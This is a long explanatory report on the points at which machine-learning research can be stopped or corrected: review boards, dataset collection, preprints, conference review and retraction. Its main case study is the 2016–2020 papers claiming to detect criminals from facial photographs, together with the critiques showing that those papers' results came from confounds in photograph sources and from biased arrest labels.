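# How machine-learning research communities police dangerous or pseudoscientific research

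## How machine-learning research is published, and where it can be stopped

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2016, several groups of researchers have used it to build systems that they say can infer criminality, sexual orientation, ethnicity or character from a photograph of a face. Other researchers responded with rebuttals and open letters, publishers retracted some of the papers, and conferences began to ask authors about the social consequences of their work and to send some submissions to ethics reviewers. There have also been disputes over research in computer security, biology and large AI models, where people feared the research because it worked.

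No single body licenses machine-learning research. People can stop, delay, change or restrict a project only at a few points between the first idea and the day others can use the result. In this report, a gate is any such point.

### Physiognomy, the older version of the idea

Physiognomy is the practice of judging character from facial features. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* traces it to ancient Greece and China, and dates its popularity in Europe to the end of the 1700s, when Johann Kaspar Lavater published *Essays on Physiognomy* and guidebooks let readers match a feature to a trait. By the 1890s officials were using it, and British teachers were encouraged to pick out "feeble-minded" children by their looks, with prompts such as whether a child appeared stupid or bright. The Italian physician Cesare Lombroso argued that many criminals were born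 criminals, throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, and that their bodies showed it. According to *Biology and Criminology*, his *Criminal Man* (1876) opens with the measurements of 66 skulls and classes 39 of them as abnormally small.

Specialists were losing patience with Lombroso's views by the end of the nineteenth century. An 1899 editorial in an Atlanta medical journal, *Professor Lombroso and Vacher's Brain*, said they listened to him "with one eye closed and the tongue in the cheek". In 1913 the English prison doctor Charles Goring published *The English Convict*, which statistically compared some 3,000 convicts with people outside prison and found no physical criminal type. A medical commentary, *Science and Pseudo-Science* (1917), called the Lombrosian views absurd and blamed their spread on the word "scientific", which the public took to mean true when it meant only methodical.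 *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* places modern face classifiers in the same tradition, including the one in a 2016 preprint on criminality.

### Approval by a review board

A university group in the United States that wants to test whether software can tell some trait from a face may need approval from an institutional review board (IRB) before it collects any data. An IRB is a committee that vets research on human subjects. The federal regulation governing these boards, the Common Rule, applies to research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Under the version in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. It can approve a study, demand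 changes or refuse it, and federally supported research that needs its approval cannot start without it. On paper, this check is stronger than any later one because it happens before the research has produced anything that could leak.

A study of photographs from the open web can escape the board's review in several ways. The rule protects a "human subject", meaning a living person with whom the researcher interacts, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. Information counts as private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public. A publicly posted portrait does not fit either description well. Even if the board decides that the pictures are private, the rule exempts the secondary use of identifiable private information that is publicly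 available. It also exempts data recorded in a form that does not readily identify people, provided the researcher does not contact or re-identify them.

Even a study that none of these exceptions covers may go ahead without consent. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a board may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the work would not be practicable without the waiver. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of ordinary daily life. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) attributes the frequent lack of consent in image datasets of people mainly to the habit of classing public data as minimal risk. Other laws can be stricter, and the same paper cites an Illinois statute on biometric information that requires consent even for public images.

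With a face classifier, though, the people most at risk are often those it is later used on, not those in the dataset. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the board weighs the risks to subjects against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board that refused a study because a police force might one day misuse the finding would exceed its remit.

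SACHRP, the committee that advises the health department on protecting people in research, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify and seek to minimise risks to any living people the research may harm, even if they do not meet the regulation's definition of human subjects. This would help a bystander to an experiment, but probably not someone whom a stranger scans years later with software built from the published paper. The recommendation also cannot overrule the regulation. *ESR* (2021) describes a different approach at Stanford University, the Ethics and Society Review, in which a panel considers risks to "human society" as well as to human subjects. Researchers must go through the review to get their grant money.

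IRBs have historically been rare in computer science, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), and critics complain that their decisions vary widely. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), which draws on interviews with security researchers, warns that boards may not understand the data, methods or risks of security research. It also notes that peer reviewers have raised problems in studies that no IRB had flagged.

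### Collecting the photographs

Face datasets once came from photography sessions, where researchers met the people they photographed. The survey *About Face* (2021) divides the history of these datasets into four periods and finds that the average dataset grew from 136 people in the first to 75,726 in the last, as researchers turned to the web. That is too many people to ask individually for permission. *Large image datasets* (2020) cites a collection of 79 million web images whose creators noted that 23% contained people. They gathered those roughly 18 million pictures without consent or IRB approval for the collection.

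A website can try to block bulk downloading, and a university can investigate its own staff, but the people in the pictures rarely know that there is anything to object to. Approval from an institutional review board (IRB) doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow the approved protocol. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes Duke MTMC, a dataset of videos of people on a university campus. Its makers had an IRB-approved protocol but later acknowledged that they had departed from it by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections. The makers of another campus dataset presented their use of a long-range camera to capture students unawares as a merit.

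Taking a dataset down does not stop people who have already copied it from using it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) noted that copies of MegaFace, a large face dataset from the University of Washington, were still circulating after its removal.

### Training a classifier, and what a good score means

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each dot. Suppose the group wants to detect left-handedness from the face. It labels each photograph 1 if the person is left-handed and 0 if right-handed. The classifier is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns the grid into a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are meaningless. The training program compares each score with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Some groups instead use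 a network that somebody else trained to recognise faces to reduce each photograph to a short list of numbers, then fit a simple statistical model to those numbers.

To test the classifier, the group sets aside part of the photographs, perhaps a fifth, before training begins. Accuracy is the share of these that the classifier gets right. Many papers instead report the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random left-hander above a random right-hander; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither number shows how often the classifier is right about the people it flags, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. Suppose one person in a hundred has the trait, and the classifier correctly classifies 90% of people with it and 90% of people without it. Among 10,000 people, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 who have the trait. It also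 flags 990 of the 9,900 who do not, so eleven of every twelve people it flags don't have the trait.

High test accuracy is good evidence that the two sets of photographs differ, but much weaker evidence that the faces do. Suppose the left-handers' pictures came from a club's website, where one photographer used warm light, and the right-handers' came from university identity cards. The classifier can score very well by detecting warm light. This is a confound, a difference between the groups that a classifier can use in place of the trait. The held-out test does not expose it, because the test photographs come from the same two sources and have the same difference in lighting. A bigger dataset from those sources does not help either.

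To check for the problem, the group can photograph everyone in the same room with the same camera, or test the finished classifier on pictures from an unrelated source. It can also blank out the faces and see whether the classifier still succeeds, which would seriously undermine the result. Cropping out the background is not enough to rule out the problem, because expression, make-up, glasses, head angle and the effects of image compression all remain within the outline of the face.

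### The preprint

Researchers can make a paper public before any reviewer has read it, usually on arXiv, a free server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share their papers. Expert volunteer moderators can decline or reclassify submissions. They check such things as scholarly form, originality, plagiarism and falsified data, but do not referee the paper. arXiv has recently tightened its rules in response to a surge of machine-written text. Surveys and position papers in computer science must now pass peer review first, The Decoder reported, but ordinary research papers are exempt. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). A careful paper about a harmful system would still meet both requirements.

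Posting a paper on arXiv is close to irreversible. Under arXiv's instructions in *Withdrawing an article*, an author can add a new version that is marked as withdrawn and displays the reason, but the earlier versions stay available in full. Under its policy in *Submission Version Availability*, every public version is a permanent part of the scientific record. This is sensible for settling who discovered what, but it means that withdrawing a paper with hazardous contents warns readers without removing those contents.

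Researchers can post a preprint before their paper goes through any of the later checks, and conferences accept this. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the field's largest conferences, allows authors to submit work that is already public as a preprint. By the time a reviewer raises an ethical concern, newspapers may have covered the paper and other groups may have copied the method.

### Review, publication and release

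Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Volunteer reviewers assess anonymised submissions, an area chair weighs the reviews, and program chairs run the process. At NeurIPS, reviewers and area chairs can refer a paper to ethics reviewers, who can comment on it but not reject it. In extreme cases, the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. NeurIPS also goes further than the Common Rule by asking authors who build a dataset from real people to get those people's explicit consent or explain why they could not. At a journal, an editor decides whether to publish a paper, with advice from referees.

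Rejection denies the authors a credential and delays them, but it does not take down the preprint, and they can submit the paper to another venue.

Releasing code and trained weights is a separate decision, made mostly by the authors, though an employer or a hosting company may intervene. NeurIPS encourages authors to share code so that others can check their results, and asks them to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before getting access. These requests conflict because an outsider who suspects a confound needs the working system to prove it, but the same files let anyone run the system on a stranger's photograph.

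### Correction, expression of concern, retraction

After a paper is published, the decision to correct or retract it lies mainly with editors. Many of them follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity that advises journals and revised its guidance in 2025. According to Science Editor's summary, *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, editors issue a correction for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions. They retract a paper when there is clear evidence of unreliable findings or of misconduct, which includes unethical research.

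An expression of concern warns readers of substantial, credible doubts about a paper when the editor doesn't yet have enough information to decide whether to correct or retract it. COPE now recommends issuing one if an inquiry will take several months, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. The notice may lead to a correction, a retraction or no change, and some notices stay in place permanently.

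The main purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, not to punish authors, according to COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), the version before the current one. Under those guidelines, a retracted article stays online, clearly marked, and editors remove the text only in extremely limited cases such as defamation, a breach of privacy, a court order or a serious risk to public health. The grounds for retraction include unauthorised use of data, which could matter for scraped photographs, but not the chance that someone might misuse a sound result.

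### Three kinds of objection

Critics give different kinds of reasons for stopping or retracting a paper, and a reason that matters at one stage of publication may be irrelevant at another.

- A validity objection is that the study does not show what it claims. Example: the classifier detected the warm light in the left-handers' photographs.
- A conduct objection is that the researchers did the work wrongly. Example: the makers of Duke MTMC filmed people outdoors, against their approved protocol.
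- A misuse objection is that the result or system could do serious harm in the wrong hands, even if it works. Example: a government could use an accurate ethnicity classifier to pick members of a minority out of a crowd.

Institutional review boards (IRBs) review how research is conducted. They generally don't consider how its results could be misused, because US federal rules tell them not to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Journal editors can retract a paper if its findings are invalid or the research was conducted improperly. Objections about misuse are most likely to be considered at conferences with ethics review, but by then the preprint may have been public for months.

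Critics of face classifiers often object both that the systems are invalid and that they can be misused, but these objections are partly in tension. A system that does not work cannot help police find criminals by their faces. It can still do harm if the police believe in it, just as a British teacher's faith in physiognomy could harm a pupil with a dull expression, whether or not the expression meant anything. A convincing public rebuttal reduces this danger by weakening the belief. Rebuttal does not help when people fear research because it works, and a retraction that keeps the full text online leaves the method available.

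## Papers that claimed to detect criminals from faces, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, three groups of researchers claimed that software could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Critics called the idea unsound each time, but no publisher has publicly given that as its reason for rejecting or retracting a paper. The first group's preprint stayed on arXiv. The second group retracted a journal article because they had not asked an ethics committee for approval. The third group submitted a paper to a conference, and the publisher rejected it but keeps its reasons confidential.

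### Wu and Zhang's preprint

Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University posted *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* to arXiv in November 2016. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without facial hair, scars or other markings. To represent non-criminals, they used a program to collect photographs of 1,126 men from the web, including waiters, taxi drivers, estate agents, doctors and professors. About half of these men had university degrees. The other 730 men represented criminals. A city police department supplied 400 of their photographs under a confidentiality agreement, and 330 came from the wanted notices of Chinese public security authorities.

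Wu and Zhang described the whole criminal group as convicted, although it included wanted suspects, who have often not been tried. Their breakdown of the 730 into 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders adds up to 771. A referee would probably have asked about both points, but the paper was a preprint and had not been peer-reviewed.

Wu and Zhang removed the background from each picture, leaving the face and upper neck, then shrank the image to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the tones. They trained four classifiers. Three used features they had specified in advance, such as the positions of the corners of the eyes and mouth. The fourth, a convolutional neural network, learned its own features from the pixels. To test the classifiers, they split the photographs into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had been tested. They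 repeated this procedure ten times and averaged the results.

The neural network did best, with 89.51% accuracy and an AUC of 0.954. The AUCs of the other three ranged from 0.867 to 0.930. A program that called every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time. Wu and Zhang also found that, on average, the criminals' upper lips were 23.4% more curved, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 19.6% smaller, and the inner corners of their eyes were 5.6% closer together. They took the results as evidence for "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality", and wrote that a computer, unlike a human judge, has "no biases whatsoever" from past experience, race or politics.

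Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang expected doubts about their 2016 paper, "Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images", and ran some checks. In one, they gave every photograph a random label and trained the classifiers again. Accuracy fell to about 48%, no better than chance. They concluded that the original success could "only be explained by intrinsic separability" of the two groups. This check is useful against overfitting, when a flexible program memorises quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new ones, but it cannot detect a confound. Suppose the police photographs of criminals were all slightly blurrier than the web photographs of non-criminals. Random labelling would put about half of the blurry pictures in each group, so blur would no longer help and accuracy would fall to chance, just as it would if the classifier had really been reading faces.

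Wu and Zhang had the material for better tests. Their criminal photographs came from two sources, wanted notices and a police department, so they could have checked whether a classifier could tell the two sets apart. If it could, the photographs contained detectable traces of their source. They also photographed ten male students four times each and ran the pictures through the finished classifiers. They reported that the results were consistent more than 83% of the time, which seems to mean that a student usually got the same classification in different photographs. They did not report how many of the students were classified as criminals.

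### What else differed between the photographs

The first reactions came within days. In The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016), Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at Microsoft Research, called the paper "literal phrenology" and "dangerous pseudoscience". Phrenology was the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West of the University of Washington gave a more detailed critique in Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for their course on spotting bad quantitative arguments. They found the problem in the photographs, without needing to examine the algorithms. The non-criminals' portraits came from websites, where people and companies generally choose pictures that make a good impression, while the criminals' portraits were identity photographs, which are not chosen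 for that purpose. Bergstrom and West thought the most important difference was smiling. Smiling spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip, which would explain two of the three differences in facial measurements that Wu and Zhang had reported, including their direction.

The preprint showed only six of the 1,856 photographs. The three criminals frowned or scowled, and the three non-criminals smiled faintly. Because six photographs are weak evidence, Bergstrom and West also looked at the average faces that Wu and Zhang had computed for each group, and saw the same frown and smile.

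Other evidence suggests that people's choice of photograph can matter a good deal. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a study in which participants guessed whether strangers were rich or poor. They guessed correctly about 57% of the time from dating-website photos, but only 51.5% of the time from photos taken under standardised conditions.

Even with better photographs, the labels would have been a problem. A conviction depends on the court as well as on what the defendant did, and Bergstrom and West cited research in which juries were more likely to convict unattractive people. That research mostly covered American courts, which work differently from Chinese ones, but judges can have the same prejudice. The classifier may therefore have learned which facial features make a conviction more likely.

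In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov placed this sort of work in the history of physiognomy and scientific racism, and argued that deep-learning models of criminality were badly flawed. Todorov's criticism was awkward for Wu and Zhang because they had cited his research on first impressions as a starting point. He models how people judge faces, such as whether someone looks dominant or trustworthy. People may agree on these judgments and all be wrong, but the judgments can still affect what happens to the person. In Chicago Booth's *Why Reading Faces Is a Dangerous Game*, Todorov notes that borrowers who look trustworthy are more likely to get loans, and at lower interest rates. Looking trustworthy may well help defendants with judges too. A classifier could then find a real link between faces and convictions even if faces were unrelated to crime.

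### The authors' reply

Wu and Zhang replied to their critics in May 2017 with *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which they placed before the original paper in a new arXiv version. They agreed with their critics "on the need and importance of policing AI research", but were "deeply baffled" by what they considered misrepresentation of their motives. They wrote that they had meant the paper only for academic discussion and that they strongly opposed any practical use of the method. They also regretted using the word "physiognomy", which they had chosen as the closest English term for *Mian Xiang Xue*, a Chinese folk tradition of face reading.

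Wu and Zhang conceded that treating a court conviction as the truth about a person had been "a serious oversight". They also conceded that the photographs came from different kinds of source, much as Bergstrom and West had guessed. The criminals' photographs were government-issued, while organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the others for their own websites. Wu and Zhang said they had taken steps to stop the classifiers picking up differences between cameras or traces of image compression, but a law firm's publicity photograph differs from an identity card photograph in other ways too.

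Wu and Zhang replied to the criticism about smiling that they had controlled for obvious expressions but not faint ones. They said their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal composites, only somewhat more relaxed faces, and suggested that the disagreement might be cultural. This does not help their case much, because a relaxed look is still an expression that a classifier can use.

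Critics had also noticed that some of the men in the sample portraits wore white-collared shirts and others did not. Wu and Zhang pointed out that they had cropped out the clothing before training. But they acknowledged that the collars were a clue to the men's social and economic status, which they had been unable to control for, and speculated that accuracy would drop if they could control for it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Resurrection of phrenology?* (2020) complained that Wu and Zhang still treated the use of convictions mainly as a statistical flaw.

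Wu and Zhang's complaint that they were misrepresented is only partly convincing. They were right that they had never recommended the system to the police. But they also wrote that their only motive was to see whether a machine could learn humanlike impressions of faces, although their labels came from police records rather than anyone's impressions, and in 2016 they had asked which facial features "betray its owner's propensity for crimes". They defended their neutrality with a passage from their introduction, but the sentence in it about a "gut feeling" that the study would refute physiognomy does not appear in the first version of the preprint.

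Wu's next project really did study impressions. Young Chinese men labeled pictures of women with words such as "sweet" or "pompous", and the software learned to predict the labels. Wu told Undark, for *Facing Facts* (2017), that this study "concludes NOTHING about the validity of these perceptions". Much of the dispute over the first paper would not have arisen if he and Zhang had designed it that way.

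### How many of the people it flags are criminals?

Wu and Zhang's reply also contains a good argument about base rates. Newspapers had given readers the impression that if the software called a man a criminal, it was probably right nine times in ten. Wu and Zhang worked out the true figure with Bayes' rule. They took 0.89 as the probability that the classifier flags a criminal, 0.07 as the probability that it flags a non-criminal, and 0.36% as the crime rate in China. The probability that a flagged man is a criminal is then:

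(0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 0.0439, or 4.39%

The same calculation for 100,000 men looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 320 | 40 | 360 |
| Non-criminals | 6,975 | 92,665 | 99,640 |
| Total | 7,295 | 92,705 | 100,000 |

Wu and Zhang tried to put their critics "at ease" by saying that about one in 23 men flagged by the software is a criminal. This is not very reassuring, because a police force that trusted the software would have nearly 7,000 innocent men to investigate.

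The result also depends on the crime rate. A national figure of 0.36% is a poor estimate of the share of men aged 18 to 55 who are criminals, under any definition of "criminal". If the share were 5%, 40% of the flagged men would be criminals at the same error rates.

A bigger problem is that the calculation relies on the 89% and the 7%. If the classifier was mostly detecting where a photograph came from, neither figure would hold for pictures from a single street camera. In the worst case, it would flag criminals and non-criminals equally often, so a flagged man would be no more likely to be a criminal than anyone else.

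### Hashemi and Hall's journal article

In 2020 the *Journal of Big Data*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, published *Criminal tendency detection from facial images and the gender bias effect* by M. Hashemi and M. Hall. They reported 97% accuracy with a convolutional neural network. They warned that practical applications would require great caution, but considered the result a clear sign that software could tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces.

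Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, examined the sources of Hashemi and Hall's images. Hashemi and Hall had used 5,000 mugshots from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to represent criminals, and 5,000 images from five other face datasets to represent non-criminals. Every image was greyscale, 128 by 128 pixels and roughly frontal, so the two groups looked comparable. But the mugshots were printed photographs digitised with one model of Kodak camera, whereas the other images were taken of live people with various cameras. The mugshots were PNG files, which preserve every pixel, and the others were JPEGs, which lose some detail. The mugshots had also been greyscale from the start, while Hashemi and Hall had converted the others from colour.

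Any one of these differences might be enough for a program to tell the criminal images from the others. Forensic analysts can identify a camera from the faint noise pattern its sensor leaves in every picture, and neural networks can learn to do the same. A cruder difference was that men made up 96% of the criminal images but only 75% of the others. A program that called every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would have scored 61%.

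The labels were even worse than Wu and Zhang's, because police in the United States take a mugshot after an arrest, whether or not a conviction follows. Bowyer and colleagues searched the dataset's documentation for the words "criminal", "convicted" and "guilty" and found none of them.

Hashemi and Hall noticed that their pictures came from different sources. They considered the disparities "negligible in majority of cases" but acknowledged that they might have helped the classifier slightly. Bowyer and colleagues thought it "infinitely more likely" that the classifier had relied only on these disparities.

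### The demonstration that it was an illusion

To show how easily this can happen, Bowyer and colleagues built their own criminal detector. They labelled 1,721 NIST mugshots as criminal and 1,721 pictures from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs from the web, as non-criminal. Instead of a neural network, they used an older and simpler method that divides each picture into small squares and counts the directions in which the brightness changes in each square. They trained a classifier on 60% of the images and tested it on the remaining 40%. It was right 95.86% of the time, nearly as often as Hashemi and Hall's.

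Someone who believes that criminality shows in faces could still call this result a successful replication, since mugshots probably do contain more criminals than news photographs. So Bowyer and colleagues also tested the classifier on 689 pictures from a third dataset, FERET, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. The classifier labelled 63% of them as criminals. It had evidently learned to tell NIST's photographs from news photographs, and its labels were worthless for pictures from elsewhere. According to Bowyer and colleagues, no paper claiming to read criminality from faces had reported a check of this kind, although it is easy to run.

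The experiment shows that Hashemi and Hall's accuracy is no evidence for their conclusion, because their design produces a high score whether or not criminals have distinctive faces. It does not prove which features their network used, since nobody ran that network on FERET.

Other researchers had already made the same mistake in a less sensitive field. KinFaceW-II, a dataset for software that predicts whether two people are related, used faces cropped from the same photograph for each parent and child. Lopez and colleagues showed that comparing the colours of two pictures, without analysing the faces, beat several published kinship detectors.

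Bowyer and colleagues therefore proposed that reviewers reject any paper that uses machine learning to label images if all the examples of each label come from a different source than the examples of the other labels. This rule would have stopped Hashemi and Hall's paper, and also Wu and Zhang's preprint if they had submitted it to a journal that applied the rule. A reviewer can usually check for this problem by reading one paragraph about the data, and doesn't have to judge whether the topic is acceptable.

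Bowyer and colleagues also described more persuasive tests. A researcher could compare identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or compare people with and without records in the same group photograph. To prevent researchers from endlessly tuning their software to the test pictures, an outside party could withhold the pictures and limit the number of attempts. The closest study they mention used human judges instead of software. C. E. Royer took all the faces from one source and found that people could identify the convicted at a low but above-chance rate. Royer attributed much of the judges' decision-making to context outside the face and warned against using the results in criminal justice. Todorov's point about first impressions is another possible explanation.

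Bowyer and colleagues argued that a general criminality detector is impossible in principle. They considered five photographs of one person, taken before the person thinks of committing a crime, after deciding to commit one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. A developer who labels all five "criminal" must believe that some people are born criminals. A developer who labels only the later ones must believe that intending a crime, committing it or being found guilty changes the face. Laws also vary, so someone who uses marijuana may be a criminal in one American state but not in another.

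This argument works well against the idea that faces display guilt, but less well against a purely statistical claim. Faces show sex and approximate age, and young men commit a disproportionate share of crime, so a classifier could predict convictions somewhat better than chance by identifying young men, even if nobody is born a criminal. The flawed photographs are a more serious objection to the published results than the flawed concept is.

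### The retraction

The retraction does not address these objections to the paper's validity. Hashemi and Hall's *Retraction Note* (2020) gives only one reason, that they "did not seek approval from their ethics committee" before a study that used human biometric data. Both authors agreed to the retraction. A reader who knows the paper only from the notice could reasonably suppose that the reported 97% accuracy was sound.

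A committee might also have let the study through. Hashemi and Hall worked with existing datasets, and the US rules on human subjects exempt some research on publicly available information. If they had applied for an exemption and received it, the stated ground for retraction would not have existed, but every flaw that Bowyer and colleagues found would have remained. As is normal for retracted papers, the article is still on the journal's website, labelled "RETRACTED ARTICLE", including its pictures of what the network detected in a "criminal" face.

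### Harrisburg University and the open letter

In early May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania issued a press release about another system, which it said could identify a criminal from only a photograph of a face, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". One of the researchers, Jonathan Korn, a doctoral student and former New York police officer, said such software would give law enforcement agencies "a significant advantage". Wu and Zhang had opposed practical use of their work, whereas the press release promoted the Harrisburg software for that purpose.

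People on Twitter ridiculed the claim, and the university deleted the release. Nathaniel Ashby, one of the researchers, told Vice that they would draft a new one to address the concerns (*University Deletes Press Release Promising 'Bias-Free' Criminal Detecting Algorithm*). The release reappeared unchanged in June, according to VentureBeat (*Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures*). The university said a Springer book series would publish the paper, *A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing*.

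A group of researchers calling themselves the Coalition for Critical Technology responded with an open letter to Springer dated 22 June. It came out during the protests over the death of George Floyd, in the same month that IBM said it would stop selling facial recognition to police forces. The signatories made three demands, which *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality is inherently discriminatory* quotes:

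- Springer's review committee should publicly rescind the offer of publication and explain the criteria it had used to evaluate the study.
- Springer should condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and acknowledge its own part in encouraging such work.
- All publishers should refrain from publishing similar studies in future.

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time VentureBeat covered it, and the total soon reached about 1,700. The signatories included academics from Harvard and MIT and employees of Google and Microsoft.

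On 23 June Springer said on Twitter that it would not publish the paper. Several outlets credited the campaign. Free Malaysia Today's *Amid reckoning on police racism, algorithm bias in focus* (2020) reported that an outcry from academics had "prompted the cancellation". But two days later Springer told VentureBeat that it had never accepted the paper, which the authors had submitted to a conference whose proceedings Springer was going to publish. It said the series editor had decided to reject the paper on 16 June, after peer review, and had told the authors on 22 June.

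If Springer's dates are right, the decision came six days before the date on the letter, so there was no offer to rescind. The signatories could not have known this, because the authors only heard about the decision on the day the letter came out. The ridicule in May came before the decision and may have influenced the reviewers or the editor. Springer keeps their reasons confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they rejected the paper for bad photographs, missing ethics approval, its likely use by the police or something else.

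Outsiders never got to examine the paper either. Harrisburg and one of the authors refused to give MIT Technology Review a copy, according to the magazine's report in the AI Incident Database. Bergstrom and West could critique Wu and Zhang's paper in detail because it described their data publicly, whereas Harrisburg's critics had only a press release to work from.

### Could such a system be free of racial bias?

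The letter's signatories wrote that there was no way to build a system for predicting criminality without racial bias, "because the category of 'criminality' itself is racially biased". Audrey Beard, one of the organisers, gave Vice a slightly different reason in *Over 1000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime*, saying that criminal justice data is "inherently racist". According to the letter, arrest and court records reflect whom the police choose to arrest and how judges choose to rule.

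Suppose two ethnic groups each have 1,000 members, 100 of whom have committed an offence. The police watch one group more closely and arrest 40 of its offenders, but only 20 of the other group's. If a developer labels people by arrest and trains a classifier that predicts those labels perfectly, it will flag 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second, although the groups offend at the same rate. Every test will show 100% accuracy because the test labels come from the same arrests, so the developer can truthfully say that the system is equally accurate for both groups. Adding more data labelled by arrest will not fix the problem.

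The developer could adjust the system to flag equal numbers in each group, but that correction is right only if the groups offend equally, which cannot be determined from arrest records. The signatories were therefore right to reject an unsupported promise of "no racial bias" for software trained on American arrests or convictions. Harrisburg would have had to explain what it meant by bias and how it knew the true crime rates.

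The claim is too strong as a statement about every possible system, because the distortion depends on the offence and the country. Arrests for drug possession depend heavily on where the police look, while arrests for murder probably depend on it less. Wu and Zhang used only Chinese men, so their classifier could not have learned to separate black Americans from white ones. Its likely bias, by their own account, was against the poor, which is also bad but is a different fault.

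The argument also applies to much more than software. Mayson argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that in a racially stratified world, any method of prediction will carry past inequalities into the future, and she includes the subjective judgements that officials have always made. If so, a judge who guesses which defendants are dangerous has the same problem as a machine, and banning the machine wouldn't solve it. A stronger objection to reading crime from faces is that nobody has good evidence that it works, which would be true even if police and courts were perfectly fair.

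### Refusing a whole class of research

The demand that all publishers refuse similar studies raises a broader issue of academic freedom. Harrisburg's defence was half-hearted. It said it supported academic freedom but that research by its staff "does not necessarily reflect the views and goals of this university", MyJoyOnline reported. Wu and Zhang had defended such research with more conviction in 2017, when they asked whether scientists should "forego scientific knowledge for any shade of populism".

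The academic-freedom argument is that publishers should judge a study by its methods, not its subject or conclusion. If editors wrongly reject a paper for its methods, another journal can correct the mistake, but if every publisher rules out the subject in advance, it is hard to show that they were wrong. It also matters who decides which studies are "similar".

There is also a practical argument for openness. Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral student at MIT, told Undark that he would rather academics did such work in the open than have a private company do it and sell it to a police agency. A publishers' boycott would not affect a company like Faception, an Israeli start-up that was advertising software to spot terrorists and paedophiles by their faces. Its chief executive would not disclose how the software worked or what data it was trained on.

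Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law drew the opposite conclusion from Faception's example. She told Undark that people tend to believe anything that seems to have mathematics behind it, and that papers in respectable journals could make the company's claims look better. The disagreement is partly about who reads the rebuttals. Frankle's argument works if customers hear about the criticism as well as the paper. Garvie's concern applies to a police department that sees only "97% accuracy" and the name of a journal. A retraction notice about missing paperwork would do little to change that department's view.

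Defenders of the boycott can also argue that it would not forbid anyone to do research, since authors could still post preprints. Journals already decline to review some ideas, such as perpetual-motion machines, and few people think this takes away the inventors' academic freedom.

The signatories objected to much more than face reading. They opposed research that claims to predict criminality from "biometric and/or criminal legal data", and "criminal legal data" covers much of the work on reoffending, including papers that people might want to read even if they think the projects misguided. *Skynet Alive and Well* describes an entry in a US government competition to predict which people on parole would commit new crimes, in which reducing racial bias was an explicit goal. *Abolition by Algorithm*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes using prediction to cut policing and imprisonment as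 far as possible without letting crime rise.

A literal ban might block rebuttals too. Bowyer and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on mugshots and labelled its outputs "criminal" and "non-criminal". Their purpose was obviously different, but an editor would have to judge purpose to exempt their paper, and Wu and Zhang also said they had expected to refute physiognomy.

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson instead urge lawmakers to forestall the technology. Unlike publishers, lawmakers can regulate Faception and its customers.

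The rule about photograph sources seems a better filter for journals than a list of forbidden topics. It is narrow, it lets researchers writing rebuttals explain what they are doing, and it would have excluded the two criminality papers whose data anyone has been able to inspect. It would not satisfy the signatories, because it doesn't address misuse. If someone ran the twin study and found a small but real difference, the paper would pass, and an editor who still wanted to refuse it would have to object on the basis of what the police might do with the result.

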